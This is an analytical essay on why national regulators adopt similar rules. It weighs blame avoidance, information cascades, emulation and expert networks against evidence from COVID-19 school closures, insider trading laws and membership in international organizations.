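Officials rarely admit that they adopted a rule because they were afraid to stand alone, so economists and sociologists have worked out how people would behave under different kinds of social influence, which lets others look for those patterns. Regulators might adopt the same rule because shared blame is lighter, because they copy earlier decisions, because they imitate a respected model, or because their colleagues have socialized them. Only the fear of blame and some kinds of socialization are conformity in the strict sense, because the other mechanisms also work on people who don't mind standing out.

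### Blame is lighter when others share it

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that company managers who care about their reputations may ignore what they know and copy one another's investments. This protects the managers but wastes information that would be useful to everyone else.

We can apply their reasoning to regulators with a simple version of the model in Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011). Suppose two regulators decide in turn whether to approve a drug that is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all regulators are able, meaning they read the evidence correctly 80% of the time. Any two able regulators read it the same way, even when they are wrong. The other half do no better than tossing a coin. Nobody knows who is able, so the public judges regulators by their decisions and by how the drug turns out.

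Agency A rejects the drug, but agency B's evidence favours it. The two readings cancel out, so B thinks the drug has a 50% chance of being good. The public initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B is able. If the public assumes that each agency followed its own evidence, it will revise that estimate as follows.

| B's decision | If B proves right | If B proves wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
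| Approves the drug, unlike A | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Rejects the drug, like A | 65% | 46% | 56% |

B loses a great deal if it is wrong alone but little if A is wrong too. Two able regulators never disagree in this model, so if A and B disagree, at least one of them isn't able. B therefore rejects the drug despite its own evidence. If the public realizes that B would have copied A anyway, it learns nothing from B's agreement and the figure stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

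Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that reputation can lead people to copy even when their errors are independent. Suppose everyone initially thinks the drug has a 60% chance of being good, and A approves it. If B's evidence is unfavourable, it cancels A's favourable evidence, and the chance returns to 60%. An agency that wants to be proved right will still approve, because the drug is more likely to be good than bad, so B approves. In some cases an official protecting her reputation will make the same choices as one who only wants the best result, so observers can't infer her motive from her choices alone.

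Comparing confidential advice with public decisions would help separate the two motives. Officials who fear for their reputations should follow their own evidence more often when nobody can trace a decision to them. If agencies copied one another just as closely in confidential advice, that would be evidence against fear of blame as the explanation.

### How regulators get stuck with a worse rule

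A simple example shows how fear of blame can affect a large group of regulators. Suppose a common rule fails 10% of the time and a better alternative fails 5% of the time. A regulator whose rule fails gets 10 units of blame if it used the common rule and 10 + 30s units if it used the alternative, where s is the share of its peers that use the common rule.

expected blame under the common rule = 0.10 × 10 = 1

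expected blame under the alternative = 0.05 × (10 + 30s) = 0.5 + 1.5s

The two rules bring equal expected blame when s, the share of peers using the common rule, is one third. If every peer uses the common rule, a regulator that switches halves its risk of failure but doubles its expected blame, from 1 to 2. If no peer uses it, the alternative brings 0.5 units of expected blame, and going back to the common rule would double that. Both situations are stable, so the group can settle permanently on either rule, depending on where it starts. A regulator with 30 peers will keep the common rule, though it is worse, until more than 20 of them have abandoned it.

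This also shows why an international committee could matter without any power to punish. If it recommends the alternative and regulators expect most of their peers to follow, each can switch safely. Many countries' rules would then change at about the same time, as Hanson expects.

The example gives the common rule an advantage because regulators that keep it after most others have left get no extra blame. If they instead get blame of 10 + 30(1 − s) when it fails, where s is the share of peers still using it, their expected blame is 4 − 3s and the tipping point rises from one third to seven ninths. The remaining regulators will then follow once seven of the 30 peers have switched. How long a bad rule lasts therefore depends on whether critics blame officials for falling behind their peers as well as for breaking with them.

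In this model, pressure to conform can't preserve a very bad rule. A regulator that deviates alone gets 40 units of blame for a failure, so deviating still lowers its expected blame if the alternative fails less than 2.5% of the time (0.025 × 40 = 1). But regulators are blamed only for failures that people notice, and the public will trace a death more easily to a drug an agency approved than to one it delayed. An overly strict rule may therefore seem to fail rarely, and fear of blame could preserve it even if it does more harm than the alternative.

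### Copying decisions without seeing the evidence

Regulators could also end up alike if each sincerely tried to learn from the others. In an information cascade, people follow those who decided before them and disregard their own information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that a cascade can start from little evidence.

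Suppose 40 agencies decide in turn whether to adopt a rule. Each has private evidence that points the right way 75% of the time, and can see what earlier agencies decided but not why. The first follows its evidence. If the second makes the same choice, the third will copy them even if its own evidence disagrees, because their two decisions outweigh it. The third's decision therefore adds no information, so the fourth and all later agencies will copy too.

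In this model, the agencies end up copying the wrong decision about 19% of the time. If they had pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. So when forty agencies agree, they may be relying on the judgement of only two.

Cascades are easy to break for the same reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a published study can end one even if it is less informative than a single agency's private evidence. Uniformity that comes from punishing deviants becomes harder to break as more people join. In the blame example, a study proving that the alternative is safer would not change the regulators' behavior, because they already know that. A shared rule that survives strong and widely known evidence against it is therefore probably not the result of a cascade.

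Cascades can also change direction for no good reason. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the correct choice had a 5% chance of changing at a certain point, but people's behaviour had more than a 9% chance of changing because they knew that the original decision had rested on little evidence. Governments could therefore have made the sudden joint changes in pandemic policy that Hanson cites by copying one another in good faith, without fearing disapproval.

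Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest tonsillectomy as a real example. Surgeons removed millions of children's tonsils more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, they operated six times as often in New England as in Sweden. This fits a model in which doctors copy those around them, but differences in how hospitals paid surgeons might also have contributed.

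A cascade depends on people seeing others' decisions without the evidence behind them. Regulators often publish their reasons and exchange data, so they seem less prone to cascades than surgeons were. A cascade among regulators is most plausible when they must act quickly, or when a small agency can't evaluate the evidence that a large one has published.

### Copying a model of a proper state

Sociologists doubt that governments compare options this carefully. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations in the same field become similar, and identified three processes. In the coercive process, an organization gives in to others it depends on. In the mimetic process, an organization that is unsure what to do copies others that seem successful. In the normative process, its staff bring in the standards of their profession. DiMaggio and Powell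 expected similarity to depend partly on how ambiguous an organization's goals are, how uncertain its technology is and how professional its staff are.

All three processes could affect a drug regulator. It may adopt a rule because a lender demands it, because it admires the American agency, or because its pharmacists learned the rule at university. Only the last two are the kind of social influence that could replace treaties and market power, so not every case of organizations becoming more alike supports Hanson.

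*World Society and the Nation-State* (Meyer, Boli and colleagues, 1997), a statement of world society theory, applies this kind of reasoning to whole countries. Meyer and colleagues imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on an island. Whatever its customs had been, the society would soon have government ministries and a seat at the United Nations, and economists would collect standard data on it. Nobody would have to threaten the islanders, because they and their advisers would assume that a country has these things.

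The islanders are emulating other countries, and emulation should lead countries to adopt rules they don't need. The bans on organ sales in countries with no active transplant programme may be an example. Evidence that countries adopt a rule only once they have the problem it addresses, and adapt it to their circumstances, would count against Meyer's theory.

Decoupling, in which a government adopts a rule but doesn't fully enforce it, is weaker evidence, although Meyer and colleagues predict it. A government may have a strict law and few inspectors because it sincerely admires a foreign law but lacks the money to enforce it, or because it only wants to avoid criticism and never intended to enforce it. Officials' private statements would be more informative, since only Hanson expects many officials to doubt the rules they keep.

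### Fitting in among colleagues

Regulators who meet regularly can change one another's minds. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, argued that governments facing complex technical problems turn to networks of experts, which he called epistemic communities. These experts explain what causes a problem, help governments identify their interests, and propose policies. The radiation specialists of the ICRP are an example.

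Haas's mechanism is persuasion by experts, and it depends on their authority over a subject. It should work best where the experts agree and politicians are unsure. It would count against the theory if governments ignored experts who agreed, or if they all adopted the same rule while experts were still divided. The American refusal to lower the dose limit for workers is one such case, since the regulator's own staff favoured alignment with the ICRP. One exception doesn't refute the theory, but the supporting evidence is also thin. Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the subject consisted of single case studies and focused narrowly on scientists. Studies of cases chosen because experts were influential can't show how often experts fail to persuade governments.

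People may also conform without being convinced. Goodman and Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, call this acculturation and argue that it is distinct from both persuasion and material pressure. They developed the idea to explain how human rights law influences governments. Someone who joins a group starts to behave as its members do, partly by unconsciously copying them and partly to avoid the discomfort of standing out. A new bank supervisor on an international committee might at first keep quiet about her doubts, then defend the committee's position at home because it is now her position too.

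Acculturation comes closest to Hanson's description of regulators attending the same universities and meetings. It should be stronger in officials who have belonged to a network longer and identify with it more. If newcomers and veterans conformed equally, or if countries were just as similar before their officials began to meet, acculturation would be a poor explanation. Researchers need to check the earlier period because governments may join a network when they already agree with its members.

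Critics have asked whether acculturation merely leads governments to make promises they don't keep. Goodman and Jinks (2008), in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, acknowledged that some of the evidence for acculturation consists of such broken promises, known as decoupling. The same problem could arise among regulators, since the officials who attend international meetings usually aren't the inspectors who apply the rules.

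### Who counts as a peer?

The blame example left open whom a regulator counts as peers, and the outcome depends on this. Suppose the world has two regions with 30 regulators each, and 24 in the West and six in the East use the common rule. If every regulator looks at the whole world, the share of peers using the common rule, s, is one half. That is above the tipping point of one third, so everyone adopts the common rule. If regulators fear blame just as much but look only at their own region, s is about 0.8 in the West and 0.2 in the East. The regions then grow apart, as all of the West adopts the common rule and all of the East the alternative.

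Most real regulators would pay some attention to both groups. Suppose a regulator gives weight w to its own region and 1 − w to the other. Once each region is uniform, an Eastern regulator sees a weighted share 1 − w of its peers using the common rule. It keeps the safer rule only if that share is below one third, so w must be above two thirds. If closer contact lowers w to 0.6, the East gives up the safer rule and the world becomes uniform.

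This result depends on how critics assign blame. If they also blame regulators for keeping a rule that others have abandoned, as in the version with a tipping point of seven ninths, the West conforms instead, and the safer rule spreads. Integration can therefore spread either the better or the worse rule, and a modest increase in contact may have no visible effect until contact crosses a threshold.

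In *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), Axelrod reached a similar conclusion about regions without assuming that anyone is blamed. He simulated people at fixed sites who copy their neighbours. Each person has several features, such as language and religion, and each feature can take several values. At every step the computer picks a person and a neighbour, and the person may copy a feature on which they differ. The chance of copying equals the share of features they already have in common, so it is one third if they share one feature out of three and zero if they share none.

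Everyone in this model becomes more like the people they interact with, and nobody tries to be different. Yet the simulation often ends with several regions, each uniform inside but with nothing in common with its neighbours. People can then no longer influence anyone across a border, so change stops. The separate regions depend on the rule that similar people influence each other more. According to slides by the Spanish research institute IFISC, a simulation without that rule always ended in a single culture.

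However, Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, report that the diversity between Axelrod's regions collapses in later versions of his model where people occasionally change a feature at random. A random change can give two neighbours from different regions something in common, so they start copying each other again. Flache and Macy made the regions much more durable by letting people respond to several neighbours at once instead of one at a time. In their version, a person who picks up a foreign habit usually drops it because the rest of the group still does things the old way. Flache and Macy conclude that groups may preserve global diversity by discouraging experiments among their own members.

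If regulators in a region discourage deviation strongly enough, they may also keep out the rules of other regions. Conformity could therefore preserve differences between regions, contrary to the usual view that it makes the whole world alike. The comparison is limited because the people in Axelrod's model can't move, whereas regulators can travel to meet distant counterparts and ignore neighboring countries.

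*How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008) found that homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, has no effect on messages that someone broadcasts to the whole network, but greatly slows learning when people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. Suppose two equal groups hold different opinions, and in each round everyone gives 90% of the weight to their own group's average and 10% to the other's. The gap between the groups shrinks by a fifth per round, so it takes 11 rounds to fall below a tenth of its original size. If people give 60% to their own group, it takes two rounds.

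The groups in this example eventually agree, unlike Axelrod's regions, because they never entirely stop listening to each other. A World Health Organization guideline resembles a broadcast, because every agency can read it on the same day. Opinions about whether a guideline deserves respect probably spread more slowly, through conversations among colleagues who trust each other. Regions could therefore have the same documents for years before they agree on what to do with them.

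Close-knit groups can also affect which rules get tried. *Diffusion and Contagion in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents and Homophily* (2011) shows that homophily can help a new practice get started, though it may also limit how far the practice spreads. In the blame example, a region of six regulators needs only a few to agree before a new rule becomes safe for the rest, while a worldwide group would need dozens. But a cautious group may never learn whether a new rule would work better. In the model of *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026), people learn about a risky option from others who have tried it, so a group that rarely tries it can end up avoiding it altogether if its members mostly observe one another.

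Conformity alone therefore doesn't necessarily produce a worldwide community of regulators, because the outcome depends on whom regulators regard as peers. Meyer's models of a proper state are worldwide by definition, but the other mechanisms may be confined to a region, a language group or an alliance. Regulators also don't entirely choose their peers. A Danish official may have close colleagues on four continents, but if a rule fails, Danish newspapers may ask only what Sweden and Germany do.

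## Does the evidence show imitation or some other cause?

Similar rules alone can't show why governments adopted them, so researchers study the order in which countries acted and what the early and late adopters had in common. They have had enough data on pandemic restrictions and insider trading laws to test some of the mechanisms. A few researchers have also run experiments on officials and voters.

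### Five possible causes

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, ask why so many countries opened their markets and became democracies in the late twentieth century. They distinguish four ways in which one government's choice can affect another's. The alternative explanation is that governments decided independently, perhaps because the same shock hit them all.

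| Cause | Why a government adopts the rule | What should predict adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A powerful state or lender makes refusal costly | Dependence on a state or lender that wants the rule |
| Competition | Rivals for trade or investment have gained an advantage from it | Adoption by countries that sell similar goods or seek the same investors |
| Learning | It had good results elsewhere | Measurable success abroad |
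| Emulation | Respected countries or experts treat it as proper | Shared culture or professional ties, whether or not the rule worked |
| Common shock | The same event hits many countries | Exposure to the event, with other governments' choices adding nothing |

This scheme has no separate category for conformity. A regulator who copies her peers for fear of blame would usually look like an emulator, because both follow their peers whether or not the rule worked.

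The pace of adoption isn't enough to distinguish these causes. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few countries go first, many follow quickly and the rest trickle in. Independent decisions can produce this curve, although people tend to read it as a sign of copying. Suppose 100 governments each limit car exhaust once a quarter of their citizens own cars, and most countries reach that point in the same two decades. Adoption will then follow an S-shaped curve even if no government has looked abroad.

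Simmons and colleagues' approach is to measure several possible causes at once and see which best predicts adoption. In one study they introduce, developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors when their main competitors had signed, while a shared region, language or colonial past made no detectable difference, which suggests competition. In another, on cuts in public employment, governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it, so they learned mainly the lessons that influential economists already favoured.

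The method is weakest at identifying emulation, which researchers infer partly from the similarity that other causes don't explain. If they measure success badly, they will mistake some learning for emulation. Gilardi (2016) lists three kinds of success that governments can learn from: whether a policy met its goals, how hard it was to implement, and whether it won political support. If a minister copies a neighbour's ineffective policy because it was popular, he has learned something about politics, but a study that measures only the policy's results would count this as emulation.

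### Closing schools in March 2020

Hanson's main example of a sudden joint change is pandemic policy in early 2020. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues studied this period in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (2020). They recorded when 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, applied five measures nationwide between 15 January and 30 March: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting domestic movement, and running public information campaigns. Four of the five spread to about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March.

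The researchers used a Cox model, which estimates how much different factors raise or lower the daily rate at which countries adopt a measure they don't yet have. Days are counted from each country's first reported infection. A ratio of 1.32 means a rate 32% higher, and a ratio of 0.70 means a rate 30% lower.

| Difference between countries | Ratio of adoption rates |
|---|---|
| One more country in the region has adopted the measure | 1.32 |
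| One more point on a 100-point scale of electoral democracy | 0.94 |
| One more hospital bed per 1,000 people | 0.70 |
| Population about 2.7 times as dense | 2.01 |
| One more COVID-19 death per 100,000 people | 0.10, but very imprecise |

A government with a 4% chance of closing its schools on a given day would have about a 9% chance (4% × 1.32³) if three more countries in its region closed theirs. By contrast, the number of deaths in a country did not predict well when its government would act.

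Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments mostly followed one another rather than responding to their own needs, with population density as the exception. Their table suggests a second exception, since countries with more hospital beds were able to wait longer and did so.

Each additional point for democracy lowered the rate of adoption by about 6%, so a country nine points above another, or one standard deviation, adopted measures at a little over half the other's rate (0.939⁹ ≈ 0.57). But the more democratic countries were also more sensitive to their neighbours, which the researchers had not expected. Their estimates imply that each further adopter in the region raised the rate by about 22% in a country that scored 74 for democracy, and by about 55% in one that scored 92. A free press and an opposition may explain both results, because they make a government hesitate to close schools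 but also put pressure on it to do so once a neighbouring country has.

### Imitation or shared alarm?

A neighbour's decision may also predict a government's own because both governments are reacting to the same danger. Deaths from an epidemic lag infections by about three weeks. If infections double every three days, they double seven times in those three weeks and grow 128-fold. Two health ministries could see from private reports that their hospitals were filling, and one could act on Monday and the other on Thursday, while the death counts in both countries were still tiny. In a regression that includes deaths but not those reports, the second ministry would appear to have copied the first.

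To address this problem, Sebhatu and colleagues counted adopters in a country's own region. Adoption across the whole OECD had a similar but weaker effect, as one would expect if governments watch their neighbours most. But epidemics are regional too, so they could produce the same pattern. The regions are also only a rough guide to which countries are neighbours. Italy is in Southern Europe and Austria in Western Europe, so Italy's lockdown didn't count as a neighbour's decision for Austria, although the two share a border.

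Shen and Vega (2025), in *Diffusion by Leadership*, found a better way to distinguish governments' alarm from their trust in WHO advice. On 11 March 2020 the WHO declared a pandemic. It had suggested closing schools and workplaces and cancelling large events, but had advised against restricting travel. The declaration should have sped up all of these measures if it merely frightened governments, but only the recommended ones if governments trusted the WHO's judgement.

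In Shen and Vega's worldwide data, governments adopted all three recommended measures significantly faster in the five days from the declaration. Thirty-one countries closed their schools in that time and 46 cancelled public events. The declaration had no detectable effect on restrictions on domestic or international travel. This supports the view that governments were following a respected adviser that had no power to punish them. The comparison isn't perfect, because many governments had already restricted international travel, and those that hadn't may have been the most reluctant.

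Governments ignored the WHO's advice about what not to do, even though the International Health Regulations, which bind its members, limit travel restrictions. They did seem to follow each other, since earlier adoption by other countries, in the region and worldwide, predicted all five measures. A country's own capacity to cope with an epidemic didn't predict any of them. Thirteen countries closed their schools before reporting a single case, so they can't have been responding to known infections at home, but they may have been responding to the news from Italy, which they had all seen.

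Competition is an unlikely explanation, because a country that kept its shops and factories open while its neighbours closed theirs would have gained business. Coercion is unlikely too, since nobody threatened rich countries with sanctions for keeping schools open. But some governments were coordinating. European Union leaders discussed the pandemic by video on 10 March, and anything they agreed there would show up as imitation in the regressions.

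### Why didn't reopening spread?

*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) uses a daily index of how strict COVID restrictions were in each of the 38 OECD countries. It covers about two years, in which governments lifted restrictions as well as imposed them. The main result, as summarized in Poliscidata's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*, is that governments tended to tighten restrictions after their neighbours had, but their neighbours' relaxations had no discernible effect on them.

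In *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an essay for ECAEF, a foundation that promotes free-market economics, Curini reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in neighbours' strictness had roughly double the effect of an equivalent increase in a country's own deaths. Governments copied the countries nearest to them rather than those that had contained the virus best, and Curini takes this as evidence of emulation and against learning. This inference is reasonable for 2021, when governments could compare results. It is weaker for March 2020, when there were few results to compare and a neighbour's lockdown mainly showed how close the danger was.

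Fear of blame could explain the asymmetry, but only if critics attack governments for being laxer than their neighbours and not for being stricter. This would be MacKerron's ratchet from nuclear regulation, but over weeks instead of decades. If critics punished governments for differing from their neighbours in either direction, as Hanson's theory implies, reopening should also have spread from country to country.

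Shen and Vega explain the travel bans similarly. They suggest that governments facing heavy losses "would rather fail by action than by inaction". Deaths are also easier to notice than the harm from closed schools, which appears over years.

Curini gives three reasons why restrictions lasted: emergency committees and newly famous experts had an interest in keeping them, people overestimated the risk of lifting them, and leaders feared looking inconsistent if they changed course. Only the last is clearly about blame. He also thinks governments kept many restrictions too long, but the asymmetry doesn't prove this, since governments could have reopened at the right time without copying anyone.

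The virus may have caused some of the asymmetry. Infections can rise suddenly in several neighbouring countries at once, then fall at different speeds depending on each country's restrictions, weather and vaccinations. Governments also have more reason to treat a neighbour's new lockdown as a signal, because infections may soon cross the border, than its reopening, which mostly reflects conditions in its own hospitals.

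Curini and colleagues also found that countries with weaker institutions imitated more. According to Curini, Switzerland reopened its ski resorts in the winter of 2020–21 because it trusted its hospitals to cope, while Italy kept its resorts closed. The finding about weaker institutions seems to conflict with the finding that stronger democracies were more sensitive to their neighbours, since strong democracies in the OECD usually have strong institutions. Both could be true if well-run countries copied others in the confusing first month and relied on their own data afterwards. Checking this would require running one model on both periods.

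### Sweden on its own

Sweden kept schools open for children under 16 after Denmark and Norway announced school closures on 11 and 12 March. As a strong democracy whose neighbours were closing schools, it should have been among the easiest countries to influence. It relied mainly on advice, although it did ban large gatherings and move older students to online lessons.

Foreign newspapers spent months criticizing Sweden for this, and when Denmark and Norway reopened their borders to each other in June 2020, both kept restrictions on most of Sweden. Sweden had far more infections at the time, so its neighbours had a medical reason to keep Swedes out, though the restrictions also look like punishment for deviating. By the end of 2020 Sweden's death rate from COVID-19 was about ten times Norway's. Over the whole pandemic, several estimates put its excess deaths among the lowest in Europe, so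 critics and defenders can each cite a period that supports their view.

Swedish ministers may not tell an agency how to decide individual cases, and by custom they leave much to the agencies' experts. During the pandemic the Public Health Agency and its chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, explained the policy to the public and took much of the criticism. That fits an explanation based on blame avoidance, because politicians who can point to an expert agency risk less when their policy differs from other countries'. But Swedish law also gave the government few powers to confine people in peacetime, which would have slowed a lockdown even if ministers had wanted one.

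Hanson would expect a regulator to avoid this position. Tegnell's agency took it and held it through the spring and summer, before Sweden tightened its rules in the second wave that autumn. This shows that a regulator could resist pressure to conform even when other governments were paying close attention, but one exception can't show how strong the pressure was on everyone else.

### Insider trading laws

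Pandemic policy involved presidents and prime ministers, whereas Hanson's theory is about specialists who work quietly. Laws on insider trading (dealing in shares on the basis of confidential information) fit the theory better, because securities regulators promote and enforce them.

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, examined all 103 countries that then had stock markets.

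| | Before 1990 | By the time of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with an insider trading law | 34 | 87 |
| Countries that had prosecuted anyone under it | 9 | 38 |
| Share of countries with a law that had used it | 26% | 44% |

The law spread very quickly, but more than half the countries that had adopted it had never enforced it. Bhattacharya and Daouk found that the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding a country's shares, did not change when a country passed the law but fell significantly after the first prosecution. A government that wanted cheaper capital for its companies therefore gained nothing measurable from the law alone.

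This makes learning a poor explanation for the unused laws, though not an impossible one. Governments in the 1990s couldn't have read a study from 2002, and some may have expected a benefit that never came. Others may have meant to enforce the law and failed. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) list weak political will, poorly funded regulators, a high burden of proof and unfriendly courts as possible reasons for the lack of enforcement in emerging markets.

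They also note that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD and the European Union were asking or advising their members to adopt securities laws. A poor country may have passed one because it admired the idea or because it wanted to please a lender. Simmons and colleagues make the same point about the IMF, whose advice governments may follow for the money or because they respect its economists.

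The benefits of enforcement also varied. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, which covers 48 countries from 1980 to 2003, reports that after the first enforcement, share prices reflected more information about individual companies in developed markets, but not significantly more in emerging ones. Insiders in emerging markets had been an important source of information in prices, and enforcement largely removed that source. Countries adopted much the same law whether or not they stood to gain from it, as one would expect if they were emulating others or giving in to pressure.

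Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, tested whether contact between regulators affected countries' adoption and enforcement of insider trading rules, using data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. They found that direct ties to powerful regulators made a country more likely to adopt the rules. Membership in the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), where regulators exchange advice on good practice, made it more likely to enforce them afterwards.

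Countries in the network were more likely to take on the expense of enforcing the law. This is surprising if regulators only wanted to look respectable to foreign colleagues, because a law that nobody used would often have been enough, as strict pollution limits were in Eastern Europe. IOSCO's meetings may have taught officials how to build a case, or foreign colleagues may have been able to tell which regulators were serious, since prosecutions are public and can be counted.

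The adoption result is harder to attribute to a community of equals. A powerful regulator can offer help with investigations and access to a large market, so a tie to one may work through bargaining or dependence as much as through respect. Regulators who already planned to prosecute insiders may also have been more likely to join IOSCO. *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation* (2014) examines what leads countries to join such networks, and calls this question "logically prior" to others about the networks.

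### Experiments on voters and officials

An experiment avoids self-selection because the researcher randomly chooses who hears about other countries. Linos (2011), in *Diffusion through Democracy*, ran one on American voters' views of family policies such as maternity leave. Voters shifted their positions substantially when she told them what foreign governments had chosen or what the United Nations recommended.

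Unlike Hanson, Linos argues that the pressure to copy comes from voters. In her account, voters keep politicians from simply following their foreign counterparts, but a foreign example can persuade voters and so give politicians an electoral reason to copy it. She also found that OECD governments were especially likely to copy countries that their citizens followed in the news, which tend to be large or nearby. That could explain why pandemic restrictions spread between neighbours even if their ministers never spoke to each other.

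In an experiment for *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Butler, Volden and colleagues described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures to American municipal officials, then offered them the chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology predisposed them against a policy were less interested, but their interest recovered if the description emphasized that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. The same officials were therefore open to both learning and emulation, so a study that assigns each adoption to a single cause may draw a distinction that the officials themselves don't make.

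Officials may not learn from good evidence even when they say they want it. Hawkins, Wolferts and Nielson (2018), in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, note that researchers have evaluated thousands of policies in developing countries but that policymakers rarely use the results. They built a website summarizing more than 400 studies and tested which messages would interest officials in Peru. Cruz and Pereira (2025), in *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, consider it established that policymakers learn more readily from neighbors, but say the reason remains unclear. They use two field experiments in three democracies to investigate it.

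These experiments measure opinions and curiosity. None shows that an official changed a rule, and none tests for fear of blame by comparing officials' public choices with their confidential ones.

Researchers can identify competition and dependence fairly well, because they can list a country's rivals and lenders before it acts. They can also show that other countries' choices predict a government's own better than several measures of domestic need do. The other causes are hard to tell apart. A health minister who closes schools a day after a neighbouring country does may not know himself whether he took its decision as a warning, admired it or feared the next day's headlines.

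## Is the world becoming one community or several regional ones?

Hanson's claim assumes that contact among countries is growing and is worldwide. Researchers have tested this with records of countries' memberships in international organizations and with surveys of people's values. Countries share far more memberships than they did in 1950, but many of the newer organizations are regional, and people's values have moved further apart since the 1980s.

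### More organizations with less in common

Beckfield (2008), in *The Dual World Polity*, mapped which states belonged to which intergovernmental organizations, such as the United Nations (UN) or the Arab League, in 1950 and 2000. Between those years, the number of organizations in his data grew from 119 to 330, and the number of states from 82 to 190.

The membership lists form two networks. Two states have a link if they belong to the same organization, and two organizations have a link if some state belongs to both. Beckfield calculated the density of each network:

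density = pairs with a link ÷ all possible pairs

He also calculated a centralization score for each network. The score is 0 if every member has the same number of links, and 1 if a single hub has links to all the others and they have none to each other.

| | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of states that share an organization | 90% | 99.9% |
| Organizations shared by an average pair of states | 12.7 | 29.0 |
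| Centralization among states | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Pairs of organizations that share a member state | 79% | 53% |
| Centralization among organizations | 0.21 | 0.48 |

States became more closely connected while organizations came to have fewer members in common, which Beckfield describes as fragmentation. But this can happen without any country losing contact with another. Suppose three European and three African countries all belong to the UN, and each continent then founds two organizations of its own. All 15 pairs of countries still share the UN, and the average number of organizations they share rises from 1 to 1.8. But four of the ten pairs of organizations now have no member in common, because one is European and the other African. The UN has also become a hub, since it is the only organization that shares members with all the others.

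In this example every country is at least as well connected as before, but neighbours now share three organizations, while countries on different continents still share one. Beckfield argues that this matters because states could have founded more worldwide organizations instead. A Kenyan official may still meet Europeans as often as before but meet other Africans three times as often, which could affect whom she imitates if regulators learn whom to imitate by meeting them.

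Beckfield also checked whether new organizations alone explained the change by comparing ten prominent ones that existed in both years. The share of pairs with a common member still fell, from 76% to 67%, but with ten organizations that is a drop from 34 of 45 pairs to 30. It seems to come from a single organization, since the overlap among the other nine hardly changed. In 1950 the members of the Caribbean Commission were Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States, which between them belonged to nearly every other organization on the list. Beckfield's data for 2000 replace it with the Caribbean Community, whose members are Caribbean countries that don't belong to NATO or the European organizations. The drop therefore reflects the end of colonial rule more than a shift toward regional communities.

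Another of Beckfield's tests gave evidence against regional divergence, in which countries grow more alike within regions while the regions grow apart. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had divided the world into about nine civilizations, which largely follow geography, and predicted that they would increasingly come into conflict. Beckfield found that states of the same civilization tended to belong to more of the same organizations, but the correlation weakened from 0.44 in 1950 to 0.33 in 2000. For the most prominent organizations, it barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.31. Regional and cultural groups were still easy to see in 2000, when the United States shared nine prominent organizations with Germany and only two with Algeria.

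In *The Social Structure of the World Polity* (2007; final version 2010), Beckfield extended the analysis back to 1820. He again found growing fragmentation, which he attributed to a recent rise in regional organizations.

World society theorists can accept most of these numbers. Their theory correctly predicts that nearly all states will join the same network and that ties between states will depend less on culture. They can add that a regional organization may spread a worldwide model. The European and African human rights treaties, for instance, invoke the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Beckfield acknowledges that he measured the connections and not what passes through them, and suggests comparing the policies that global and regional organizations promote. The network of nongovernmental organizations, which the theory also credits with spreading models, grew denser between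 1950 and 2008, although Western countries remained much better connected than the rest of the world.

### Informal organizations

*The Supply of Informal International Governance* (Manulak and Snidal) reports that the number of formal intergovernmental organizations rose only from 320 to 340 after 1990 and then levelled off, while the number of informal ones grew from 27 to more than 140. Informal organizations, such as the G20 group of large economies, have no binding treaty and no permanent staff. *Information Fragmentation and Global Governance in Hard Times* (Morse 2025) likewise describes formal organizations as gridlocked while informal ones multiply.

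Under a broader definition, which includes informal organizations with a permanent staff, 260 have been founded since 1925. They have about as many members as formal organizations, but their memberships overlap much less. These figures support the political scientists Brian Greenhill and Yonatan Lupu's argument that fragmentation was taking place outside the formal organizations rather than among them. Informal organizations make up two thirds of some countries' memberships and less than a tenth of others'. Asian and Pacific countries rely on them more than average, while such memberships remain uncommon in the Middle East and Africa.

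Membership in small international organizations doesn't always follow geography or culture. Carnegie's *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* reviews a book in which Christina Davis argues that governments use membership to favour their allies and keep out their rivals. A regulator's foreign colleagues may therefore come mainly from countries allied with her own, whether or not those countries are in her region.

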